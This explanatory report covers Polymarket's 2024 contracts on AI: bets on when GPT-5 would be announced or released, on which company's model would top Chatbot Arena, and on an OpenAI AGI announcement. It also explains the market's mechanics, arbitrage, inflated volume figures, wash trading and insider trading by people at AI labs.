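# Polymarket's AI contracts in 2024: model releases, leaderboard rankings and an OpenAI AGI announcement

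## How Polymarket worked and how large its AI betting was in 2024

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Shayne Coplan founded it in New York in 2020, and it became widely known in 2024, when its traders bet billions of dollars on the US presidential election. It also offered a much smaller set of contracts on artificial intelligence. Traders could bet on when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would release a model called GPT-5, and on which company's model would rank first at the end of a month on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on blind user votes. They could also bet on whether OpenAI would announce that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. How reliable the prices of these contracts are as forecasts depends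 partly on the trading rules and partly on how much money backed each price.

### From purchase to payout

Each contract is based on a yes-or-no question, and traders buy Yes or No shares in it. At the end, each winning share pays one dollar in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the US dollar, and each losing share pays nothing. A Yes price of 20 cents therefore implies a probability of about 20%. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) states the two assumptions behind this reading: traders are indifferent to risk, and they place no value on getting their money sooner. The second assumption is doubtful for a contract that runs all year. Someone who pays 97 cents for a No share in January earns at most three cents in December, a lower return than US Treasury bills paid in 2024, so the Yes price can stay at a few cents even when hardly anyone expects the event.

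Traders set the prices themselves by submitting offers to buy or sell, and an order book lists the offers that nobody has yet accepted. Polymarket matches the offers on its own servers, and a program on Polygon, a public blockchain, then carries out and records each trade.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, illustrate how shares are created. Suppose one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No. The exchange locks up the combined dollar, creates one Yes share and one No share, and gives each trader the share they bid for. If the answer is yes, the first trader collects the dollar, making a 40-cent profit, and the second loses 40 cents. When a Yes holder and a No holder both want to sell and their asking prices add up to a dollar, the exchange destroys the pair of shares and splits the dollar between them. In other trades,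 an existing share passes from a seller to a buyer. Polymarket holds no position in these trades, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) noted that it did not charge fees.

Each contract has written rules that define what counts as the event and often name the sources used to determine the outcome. Polymarket leaves that decision, called the resolution, to the UMA oracle, a separate blockchain system. A proposer reports the outcome, and any participant can dispute the report during a challenge window. The report stands unless someone disputes it, in which case holders of UMA's own token vote on the outcome.

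Saguillo and colleagues point to two weaknesses in how markets are resolved. Large token holders have much of the voting power, and the available answers can fail to match the outcome. At the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's format allowed only one name to resolve Yes. AI contracts are open to similar problems because people can disagree about what words like "release" and "achieve" mean.

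### Groups of linked contracts

For questions with more than two possible answers, Polymarket uses a multi-outcome group, which has one yes-or-no contract per answer. Exactly one of these contracts can resolve Yes. The presidential election had separate contracts for Trump, Harris, Joe Biden, Nikki Haley, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reconstructs the prices on 17 October 2024 as 62.0 cents for Trump, 37.8 cents for Harris and about a tenth of a cent each for Biden, Haley and Kennedy. These prices add up to almost exactly one dollar.

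The prices of the Yes shares in a group should add up to one dollar, because a trader who owns one Yes share in every answer is certain to collect one dollar. But no rule requires them to. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* that each contract in a group has its own order book, with no automatic link to the others. Arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices without betting on the outcome, keeps the prices in line.

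In an invented group with four answers, Yes shares cost 48, 29, 12 and 5 cents, for a total of 94 cents. A trader who buys one of each collects a dollar at resolution, whichever answer is right, and makes six cents. A thousand sets would cost $940 and return $1,000, if enough shares were on offer at those prices. The buying pushes the prices up, which closes the gap between their total and a dollar.

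If the four Yes prices instead added up to $1.06, the trader would buy No on every answer. Four No shares would cost $4.00 minus $1.06, or $2.94. Three of the four must win and pay $3.00, so the profit is again six cents. In general, the profit per set is the difference between the sum of the Yes prices and one dollar.

The trade carries risk because the orders go through one at a time, so a price can move after the trader has bought half the set. When the prices in a group do not sum to a dollar, they need rescaling before they can be read as a forecast. In the example above, the leading answer's 48 cents out of 94 becomes 51%.

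Saguillo and colleagues measured how often such gaps opened and who profited. They examined all 17,218 contracts that resolved between 1 April 2024 and 1 April 2025. About half were standalone, and the rest belonged to 1,578 groups. They used blockchain data to compute each share's average price over short intervals, and ignored periods when one outcome was priced above 95 cents. In 7,051 individual contracts, Yes and No together cost less than a dollar at least once, and 662 of the groups had at least one gap. They also looked for contradictions between separate questions, such as who would win the election and by what margin. They used a language model to screen 46,360 pairs of election questions for logical links, then checked the results by hand, which left 13 usable pairs.

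The researchers then searched 86 million orders for accounts that had exploited the gaps, and estimated total profits of about $40 million. Trades within groups made roughly $29 million, including $17.3 million from buying No. Trades within single contracts made about $10.6 million, and trades across separate questions made less than $100,000. One account made $2.0 million. The method treats an account's purchases within about an hour as one strategy, so it could mistake an ordinary change of mind for arbitrage. Still, the sums are large enough to show that professionals watched the busy contracts for pricing errors and found them often enough to profit. Most of the profit from groups came from politics, and the study has no separate figure for AI.

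### Who could list a contract, and who could trade

Users could not open their own contracts, but they could suggest them on Polymarket's Discord server or by tagging its Twitter account. According to Saguillo and colleagues, a suggestion needed a title, a source for the resolution and evidence that people wanted to trade it. Polymarket decided which contracts to open, so the AI questions of 2024 are the ones it expected to draw traders, not necessarily the ones researchers would most like answered.

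Americans were not allowed to trade on Polymarket in 2024. In January 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, fined Polymarket $1.4 million for running an unregistered trading platform, and the company agreed to wind down its US business. Fortune (2024) wrote that the action forced the company offshore. The block on US customers lasted until December 2025, but Sirolly and colleagues note that users could get around it with a VPN, software that disguises a computer's location, and that Polymarket did not verify their identities. The ban officially excluded most employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the people best placed to know what the labs were about to do. The trading records show only wallet addresses, so they can't be used to tell how many of these employees stayed away.

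### The election boom and the AI contracts beside it

Polymarket was a small site at the start of 2024, with $54 million in trading in January, according to CoinGlass' *Polymarket's huge year*. Dune's *Polymarket's Rise* reports that daily users averaged under 300 until May and had passed 2,000 by 1 July, with a spike on 28 June, the day after the first presidential debate. By 16 September, the presidential election contracts alone had reached $910 million, against $37 million for the same race at PredictIt, a rival. They stood at $3.3 billion on election day, according to *The false premise of prediction markets* (Garfinkle, 2024), and finished above $3.7 billion. CoinGlass reports more than $2.6 billion in trading across the whole site in November and a 34% fall in December, after the election.

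PolyCoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* lists a volume of $907,000 for the AGI contract, which opened on 30 December 2023 and ran to the end of 2024. Accrue's record of the same title gives the same figure. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists $733,000 for a contract on whether GPT-5 would be released to the public in 2024.

| Question | Volume | Record |
|---|---|---|
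| Presidential election winner, final | over $3.7 billion | Saguillo and colleagues |
| Presidential election winner, 16 September 2024 | $910 million | Astral Codex Ten |
| Super Bowl | $50 million | Astral Codex Ten |
| World Series | $5 million | Astral Codex Ten |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2024 | $907,000 | PolyCoach |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 in 2024 | $733,000 | Struct |
| Bird flu epidemic | $141,000 | Astral Codex Ten |

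The AGI contract traded about $1 for every $4,000 traded in the presidential group. Struct counts only 3,032 traders in the AGI contract and 2,783 in the GPT-5 contract, and many people may have traded in both. The bets were mostly modest, with volume averaging around $300 per trader over a full year.

No published total exists for the number of AI contracts Polymarket listed in 2024 or for their monthly trading volume. None of the closest available figures is an adequate substitute.

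- Saguillo and colleagues sorted contracts into seven topics, one of them Technology, but they did not separate AI from the rest of technology or publish its volume.
- Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, count 3,969 contracts in a "Sci-Tech" category, out of about a million, from November 2022 to April 2026. That mixes AI with everything else scientific, has no figure for 2024, and leaves out multi-outcome groups, the natural format for a bet on which company leads a leaderboard.
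- Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* shows $2.29 million for everything under one "Artificial Intelligence" tag up to April 2026. The AGI and GPT-5 contracts of 2024 alone come to $1.64 million, so the tag almost certainly misses most of the category.

Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, found that sports, politics and crypto made up 92.4% of Polymarket's dollar volume between January 2024 and March 2026. This puts a loose upper limit of 7.6% on AI's share, since the remainder also includes economics, culture, weather and other categories. But the limit depends on how contracts are labelled. Pew Research Center explains that the usual category figures count a contract under its first tag, so an AI question tagged first as politics would count as politics. Qin and Yang's public archive links trades to their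 questions, so anyone could calculate the missing AI total by classifying the questions.

### What the volume figures count

Volume is the total traded in a contract over its life. It is a poor guide to how much money was at stake at any moment, because the same dollar can be traded many times. For November 2024, CoinGlass reported more than $2.6 billion of trading but a peak of $510 million in open interest, the value of shares then outstanding. In the AGI contract, one wallet made 182 trades worth $124,000 and earned a profit of about $5,000, according to PolyCoach.

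Polymarket also counts every share traded at its face value of one dollar, whatever the buyer paid. Sirolly and colleagues calculated that 3.7 billion shares changed hands in the presidential group, for $2.0 billion. The distortion is worst for unlikely events, since a purchase of 10,000 Yes shares at two cents costs $200 and can add $10,000 to the volume. If the archived AI figures follow Polymarket's convention, as they appear to, traders paid less than the headline numbers.

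Many outside dashboards also double-counted trades. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) showed that the blockchain records each trade twice, once from each side, and that many analysts had added the two together. They counted a $4.13 sale of Yes shares as $8.26. Paradigm is an investment firm with a disclosed stake in Polymarket's competitor Kalshi, but its correction looks sound, and Mancino and colleagues adopted the same rule. According to Paradigm, monthly totals of around $2.5 billion for October and November 2024 are a sign of this error, and CoinGlass's November figure is close to that. For the whole year, The Block's *The 8 weirdest things people bet on via Polymarket in 2024* (2025) reported over $8 billion. Qin and Yang found a raw total of $8.80 billion, but only $3.91 billion after removing records that carry the exchange's own addresses, which Paradigm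 identifies with the duplicate entries. About $4 billion is the better figure for 2024.

Some of the remaining trades were fake. In a wash trade, colluding traders, or one person with several wallets, buy and sell the same shares to raise volume without changing their overall position. Sirolly and colleagues describe two wallets, MAY175 and MAY176, that passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour on 16 November 2024. This added some 656,000 shares to the volume of a contract on the margin in Pennsylvania. The likely motive was a rumoured giveaway of free tokens, which crypto companies often award to early users in proportion to their past activity. Polymarket had no fees or identity checks, so activity was easy to fake.

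Estimates of wash trading on Polymarket vary widely with the method. Fortune reported in October 2024 that the research firm Chaos Labs put it at about a third of presidential election volume. Sirolly and colleagues scored each wallet on how consistently it closed out its positions and on whether its trading partners did the same. They classed nearly 25% of all volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading, with 17% in election contracts and 45% in sports. Fan and colleagues applied the same method to the contracts in their own study and flagged 13.8% of shares. At the low end, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a median of 0.97% per contract. That figure is a floor, because the test catches only wallets that trade with themselves or immediately reverse a trade with the same partner, and misses schemes that pass shares along a chain of wallets. Sirolly and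 colleagues' method is more believable for Polymarket, though they stress that they have no confirmed cases to check it against.

Their weekly estimate peaked at nearly 60% of all trading in December 2024, the last month of both the AGI and the GPT-5 contracts. Many of the suspicious wallets traded mostly below one cent or above 99 cents, where prices tend to settle when a deadline is days away and the event has not happened. That makes the AI contracts plausible targets for wash trading. Nobody has published a wash-trading rate for these contracts, so the $907,000 and the $733,000 cannot be adjusted to remove it and are best read as upper limits on genuine trading.

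## Betting on when GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models would be released

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in 2024 Polymarket's traders bet on when its successor would arrive. One group of linked contracts covered the quarter of the year in which OpenAI would announce that it had completed GPT-5, and a separate contract covered whether the public would have access to it by 31 December 2024. Neither happened that year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

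### What counted as GPT-5

The group had four possible answers: the second, third or fourth quarter of 2024, or no announcement that year. Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?*, an archived Polymarket record, gives the rules. OpenAI had to announce the model's completion within the quarter through official company communications. Interviews and unofficial statements by employees and board members did not count, even if they came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This avoided disputes over what Altman had meant by a hint on a podcast, but traders could still use such hints to predict an official announcement.

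The release contract required public access instead. According to the rules in Struct's record, an open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta or any other private access did not. An announcement could therefore come months before a release. OpenAI, for example, announced another model, o3, in December 2024 and released it in 2025.

Both sets of rules covered any product named GPT-5, or one that succeeded GPT-4 as GPT-4 had succeeded GPT-3, and excluded GPT-4.5. The successor clause mattered because Altman had said OpenAI might not use the name GPT-5, according to *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* on Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money. The clause also meant a payout could depend on someone's judgement of how big a step a new model was.

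Kalshi, Polymarket's US rival, avoided that problem by requiring the model to be called GPT-5. Its rule, quoted in Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?*, excluded a "spiritual successor" to GPT-4. A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi and "not announced" on Polymarket would therefore have lost both bets if OpenAI had announced a true successor under another name. Some traders had seen this pair of bets as a safe profit because one of the two seemed certain to pay.

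The model that came closest to qualifying was o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI opened a preview version to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024, which probably met the test of public access. Since it was not named GPT-5, it could qualify only under the successor clause. It was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, which supported counting it as a successor. But OpenAI launched it as a separate series alongside the GPT models, and a month later staff were still discussing a different, unreleased model as GPT-4's successor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024).

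Polymarket's later drafting supports the same reading. A December 2025 contract on whether OpenAI would release a "frontier model" listed o1 and o3 as examples of qualifying models, and in Struct's copy of the rules they are separate from the GPT series. The 2024 contracts had no such line. The third-quarter contract, whose window included o1's launch, resolved No, according to Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q3 2024?*. That was the better reading of the rules, though the wording left room for dispute.

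### Turning quarterly prices into a forecast

A quarter's price is the chance, as seen today, that the announcement falls in that quarter. Dividing that price by one dollar minus the total price of all earlier quarters gives the chance of an announcement in that quarter if none has come before it, which is often more useful. The example below uses invented prices for a trader looking ahead on 1 April 2024.

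| Answer | Invented Yes price | Chance if nothing came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 8¢ | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| July to September | 22¢ | 22 ÷ 92 = 24% |
| October to December | 30¢ | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% |
| Not announced in 2024 | 40¢ | |

A trader who agrees with these prices thinks the chance of an announcement in the last quarter is below 50%, even if the first two quarters pass without one. Prices should also move without any news. If June ended without an announcement, the other three prices should rise in proportion, to about 24, 33 and 43 cents, so a higher third-quarter price in July would not mean that anyone had heard something new.

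Releasing a model to the public effectively announces that it is complete, so a release by December cannot be likelier than an announcement by December. The announcement prices for the three quarters add up to 60 cents, so the release contract should cost no more than that. A price of 45 cents would imply a 75% chance of a release before the year ends, given an announcement.

If the release contract cost 66 cents instead, a trader could buy No on it for 34 cents and Yes on all three quarterly announcement contracts for a total of 60 cents, spending 94 cents. One of the quarterly shares pays a dollar if OpenAI announces GPT-5, and the No share pays a dollar if it doesn't, because there would be no release either. The trader makes at least six cents in both cases, provided the two sets of rules lead to consistent decisions about what counts as GPT-5.

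### The signals of 2024

In March 2024, Business Insider reported that OpenAI would release GPT-5 around the middle of the year, probably in the summer. Its sources said that some business customers had already seen demonstrations, but that OpenAI was still training the model and had no fixed date for finishing safety tests. Meanwhile, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI would release other things first. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) resolved No on 1 September.

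On 13 May, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, whose name alone made it unlikely to count as GPT-5. Two weeks later the company said it had recently begun training its "next frontier model". If that model was GPT-5, OpenAI had almost no chance of announcing it by the end of June. The second-quarter contract attracted only 210 traders, and its last recorded trades priced Yes at half a cent or less, according to Struct.

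After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, Manifold's traders gave GPT-5 a 23% chance of a broad release before January 2025 and a 62% chance before March. One trader asked whether o1-preview counted as GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 eleven months after o1-preview, missing both dates.

The last big signal came on 24 October, when The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model code-named Orion by December. Altman called the story "fake news" and "random fantasy", but did not quite rule out such a model. He had recently posted that he was looking forward to the "winter constellations", which many people took as a hint about Orion. But within two days, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Orion would not come out in 2024, The Decoder reported.

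People who bought Yes after The Verge's story could have lost even if the story was correct. According to The Verge, OpenAI meant to give Orion to selected business partners first, which the release contract treated as private access. The company had also not decided whether to call the model GPT-5. In February 2025 Altman identified Orion as GPT-4.5, according to the rules of a later contract in Struct's archive. GPT-4.5 was the only name the 2024 contracts excluded.

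None of the archived records includes a dated price history for the 2024 contracts, so they don't show how far each of these events moved Polymarket's prices. The best evidence is Accrue's *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?*, which lists traders and the prices they paid. Buyers of Yes paid between 26 and 98.9 cents. The lowest price implies that traders at some point gave OpenAI roughly a 74% chance of announcing GPT-5 in 2024, which it did not do. By late 2024, Manifold's odds for January 2025 or later had reached 93%.

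All three quarterly contracts resolved No. Their trading volumes were $82,000, $354,000 and $572,000, in order. The "not announced" contract traded another $418,000, bringing the group's total to $1.4 million. Trading on the release contract ended with No at 99.9 cents.

Prices predicted the release date more accurately when the release was close. In mid-2025, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* showed a 24% chance of GPT-5's release before August and 75% before September, so about half of the probability was on August, the correct month. In the week of the launch, Polymarket showed a 75% chance of a release by 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. By then Altman had talked about the model on another podcast and details had leaked to the press.

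The archives contain no 2024 contracts on the release of a Google Gemini or Anthropic Claude model. Polymarket later reused the GPT-5 wording for both. A contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 by 31 October 2025 drew $4 million and 4,289 traders, according to Struct. Its rules excluded Gemini 2.5, and it resolved No because Google released Gemini 3.0 in November. Accrue's *Claude 5 released by…?* has matching rules that exclude Claude 4.5, and its first deadline is the end of 2025.

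### Whether and when

Traders in 2024 had good reason to expect GPT-5 and were right that it was coming, but they were wrong about the date. The October 2026 study *Whether Is Not When* suggests that this is a general weakness of Polymarket prices. Fan and colleagues looked at questions that Polymarket had listed with several deadlines, and used the prices to separate beliefs about whether an event would happen at all from beliefs about when it would happen if it did.

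The main example is the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders therefore thought a strike was 75% likely by the end of the year and, if it happened, 27% likely (20 ÷ 75) to happen by the end of February. The invented GPT-5 prices similarly imply a 60% chance of an announcement in 2024 and, if there was one, a 13% chance that it would come by June.

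The researchers built 338 such sets of deadlines from 1,551 contracts. For 282 of them, they could score the prices day by day, according to how much probability the prices had placed on what actually happened. They then compared the market's beliefs about whether and when an event would happen with separate forecasts that lacked the relevant knowledge. The first forecast used the usual rate at which such events happen, and the second kept the market's overall probability but spread it evenly across the remaining days.

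Prices beat the uninformed forecast by 0.25 bits on whether an event would happen and by 0.04 bits on when. Doubling the probability placed on the true outcome gains one bit, so prices placed about 19% and 3% more probability on the true outcomes. Only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. The timing gain could be zero, because the contracts cover just 45 separate conflicts. Almost all of it came on days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. When they thought it less than 20% likely, prices did worse on timing than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible dates. This fits the GPT-5 case, in which traders could predict the date only in the last weeks.

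The same study explains why a high accuracy figure can be misleading. In March 2025 Polymarket advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution, counting a contract as correct if its price was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no contracts had resolved No, so someone who always predicted No would score 74%. Recall is a better test of a warning. It is the share of events that happened for which the price was at least 50 cents beforehand. For 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues found that recall was 56% one day before the first news report and 43% a week before. For 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks, recall was 100% a day before and 98% a week before.

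A trader who always bet No would have been right about all three quarters and the release contract. Those four results count towards Polymarket's accuracy, but they can't be used to measure its recall, because none of the events being bet on happened.

Fan and colleagues studied only geopolitical conflicts. Model launches differ from military strikes because companies brief partners, test the product with outsiders and often want the public to anticipate it. Prices varied widely even within geopolitics. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks and meetings but 32 cents for strikes. AI releases may well be closer to the talks. Nobody has run the same test on them, so the one-eighth figure is a reason to distrust the dates implied by AI prices, but it doesn't measure how accurate those dates are.

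### Trading on inside knowledge

Hundreds of people at a lab may know a launch date before the public does. The GPT-5 contracts drew suspicions of insider trading in August 2025, when new accounts made large purchases before the launch. Later that year, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, according to Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*.

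The best-documented bets on a model release came that December. Over about a week, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and The Information reported that four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The timing is suspicious but proves little by itself. The Information also reported that people bet nearly $10 million on OpenAI's newest model that week, and with that much betting, some would pick the right days by luck.

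In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so there is no known link between the case and the GPT-5.2 bets. A spokesperson quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* said company policy bars staff from using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". The Information found other companies extending their stock-trading rules to cover prediction markets.

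Kalshi has punished at least one insider. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years after the editor traded about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos. Kalshi also fined the editor $20,000 and told federal regulators, and his employer fired him. In April 2026 the CFTC brought a case against a US soldier who had allegedly used classified intelligence to bet on Polymarket, so a trader who breaks a duty of secrecy now risks federal enforcement as well as losing a job.

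Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information and described insiders' bets as a useful "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The argument is that these bets move the price towards the correct answer, so everyone who reads the price is better informed.

The evidence for this is limited. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, summarises work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who found that 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of Polymarket prices towards the truth. That is about 54,000 accounts, and the researchers identified only 1,950 as possible users of non-public information. Most of the well-informed traders therefore seem to be skilled forecasters. Fan and colleagues found that buying by new, large or skilled accounts did not help predict an event within days once the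 current price was known. That price may already have reflected insiders' earlier trades, so this does not show that insiders contribute nothing.

Insider trading harms other traders and the insiders' employers, who never agreed to it. Whoever sells to an insider loses money to someone who already knows the result, and traders who expect this will trade less or ask for better prices, which makes the market less informative. Employers also lose control of their secrets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets on military operations in real time, foreign intelligence services can as well. A rival lab could look for a competitor's launch date in the same way, though the stakes would be lower.

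Insider bets placed in the final week before a model release do the public little good, because they can reveal the launch date only a few days early. Insiders would improve prices much more in contracts with months left to run. An OpenAI employee who knew in spring 2024 that GPT-5 would not be ready that year could have bought "not announced" and corrected the price long before October. But OpenAI could have given everyone the same information for free, as it eventually did when its spokesperson ruled out Orion for 2024.

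## Betting on which company's model would lead Chatbot Arena

Polymarket's contracts on the top AI model paid out according to which model had the highest score on Chatbot Arena at the end of a month. The outcome depended on the preferences of thousands of users, rather than on one company's decision, as with a bet on a release date.

### From blind votes to a score

Anyone could use the Arena for free in 2024. A visitor typed a prompt, saw answers from two models labelled only "Model A" and "Model B", and could keep chatting before picking a winner, calling a tie or rejecting both answers. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The Arena's creators also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). By 17 September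 2024 the site had 1,898,013 votes on 145 models, according to LMSYS's *Chat with Open Large Language Models* (2024).

A simple win rate would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch announcement, dealt with this by using Elo ratings, the system chess players use. Chiang and colleagues later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates every model's strength at once from the whole record of votes. It gives each model a number ξ and sets the chance that model 1 beats model 2 at 1/(1 + e^(−(ξ₁ − ξ₂))). The Arena picks the values of ξ that make the recorded votes most likely, then rescales them to look like Elo ratings. After rescaling, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of their comparisons equal to

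1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51.4% of its matchups against the lower-scored model, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)) = 0.514. A 100-point lead raises that to 64%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1366 means nothing by itself. A trader in Manifold's *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality* put the chance of OpenAI's best model beating Google's at 50.66%, "pretty close to a coinflip", which corresponds to a lead of about five points.

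The Arena also publishes a rank that allows for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own, so several models can share first place. Polymarket's 2024 rules instead used the score, which almost always produces a single winner.

"Best model" in these contracts therefore meant the model whose answers Arena visitors liked most on average, on prompts they chose themselves, however small its lead. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with expert raters, so the score measures something about quality. But the winner depends on the task. In mid-December 2024, the same team's web development leaderboard had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, 196 points ahead of the Google model that led the main leaderboard, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). By the formula above, Claude would win about 76%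 of web development comparisons between the two.

### The contract for 31 December 2024

Polymarket Explorer, Struct's archive of Polymarket contracts, lists the rules for the ChatGPT contract in the December group. A Yes share paid $1 if a ChatGPT model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 December. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 counted as ChatGPT. If the leaderboard was offline, the contract would stay open until the leaderboard came back.

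The alphabetical order of the names in the group decided ties. ChatGPT comes before Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, so OpenAI would have won a tie with any of them. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) had a more sensible rule for a similar question, breaking ties in rank by the higher score and then by the larger number of votes.

The contract drew 505 traders and $243,000 in volume, about a third of the figure for the GPT-5 release contract.

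On 5 December OpenAI was in first place with ChatGPT-4o-latest (2024-11-20), which had a score of 1366 according to Good Judgment Open. Google released Gemini-Exp-1206 the next day, and Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reports that it immediately took first place. Rifx.Online's *Google Gemini-Exp-1206* gives the scores as 1379 for Google and 1366 for OpenAI. A 13-point lead decided the whole payout, although under the formula it means winning only 51.9% of comparisons.

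OpenAI did not regain the lead that month. A trader in Manifold's market *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* reconstructed the rankings from the Arena's posts and found Gemini-Exp-1206 still first on 11, 19 and 30 December. Yes shares cost 0.1 or 0.2 cents in the last trades on Polymarket's ChatGPT contract.

No dated price record survives for the weeks in between, so the size and speed of the fall are unknown. Prices from just before and just after are consistent with a sharp fall. Kalshi opened a similar market in November 2024, and its traders favoured ChatGPT, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. On 3 January 2025, Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket priced Gemini at 83% and ChatGPT at 13% to lead at the end of January. Google's models still led when that contract ended, but xAI's Grok 3 overtook them on 18 February.

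People holding ChatGPT shares after 6 December had some reason for hope, since o1 was level with the new Gemini on coding. OpenAI announced o3 later that month, but this could not help them because the Arena published scores only for publicly available models.

The leader had changed several times earlier in the year. The archived Polymarket record covers only the December contract, but other sources show who led on other dates: Willison's notes, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024), Metaculus' *Will a ChatGPT model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) and Manifold's *Until what date will an OpenAI model hold the top position*.

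| Date in 2024 | Company in first place | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | Willison |
| 14 August | OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o, score 1314) | Tom's Guide |
| End of September | OpenAI | Metaculus |
| End of October | OpenAI | Manifold |
| 22 November | Google (Gemini-Exp-1121) | Willison |
| 30 December | Google (Gemini-Exp-1206) | Manifold |

It is unclear which company led at the end of November. Google was ahead on 22 November and OpenAI on 5 December, and the Arena updated its table twice between those dates, on 23 November and 2 December.

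### What traders could watch

The Arena let labs test unreleased models under invented names, and these tests were often the first public sign of a new contender. On 29 April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared. Willison guessed it was a preview of GPT-4.5. About a week later an error message showed that it belonged to OpenAI, and on 13 May OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which looked like the same model. In August a model called "anonymous-chatbot" collected more than 11,000 votes in a week. It was a new version of ChatGPT-4o, and it took first place with a 17-point lead over Google, Tom's Guide reported.

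Visitors could try these models and guess who had made them, but they could not see the scores. Arena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, gives the scores privately to the lab, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Lab employees could therefore have an advantage over other traders, as they did with release dates.

Google gave less warning because it released experimental models, with the date in the name, without waiting for a full product launch. Gemini-Exp-1114 reached joint first place on 14 November. OpenAI's new ChatGPT-4o passed it on 20 November, and Gemini-Exp-1121 took the lead a day later. Someone who bought ChatGPT shares on 5 December was betting that Google would not release another top-ranked model in the next 26 days, after it had released two in the previous 21.

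Traders could use vote counts to judge how far to trust a new score. For closely matched models, the 95% margin of error on a score from n votes is roughly 680/√n points. In December 2024 the new Gemini had about 5,000 votes and OpenAI's model had over 21,000, according to Helicone, a company that sells tools for AI developers. That gives margins of about 10 and 5 points, and about 11 points for the gap between the two scores. Google's 13-point lead was therefore probably real, but a 5-point lead on the same votes could easily have been luck. The Arena's published margins are close to this rule. On a leaderboard that Willison captured in April 2025, a model with 3,325 votes had a margin of +10/−13 points, and one with 14,849 had +5/−3.

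New votes also had no effect on the contract until the Arena's staff refreshed the table. The update log in LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* shows a refresh every few days in December, with the last labelled 30 December and the next 5 January. Once the 30 December table was up with Google in front, OpenAI needed an extra update within about a day and a half, so a price of a tenth of a cent was reasonable.

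### Separate questions and linked contracts

In September 2024, Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete for points instead of money, ran similar questions, asking separately whether each family of models would be ranked first at the end of the month. Forecasters gave ChatGPT 79%, Grok 38%, Llama 18% and Claude 14%. ChatGPT came first, so each forecast was on the right side of 50%, but the four add up to 149% even without Gemini.

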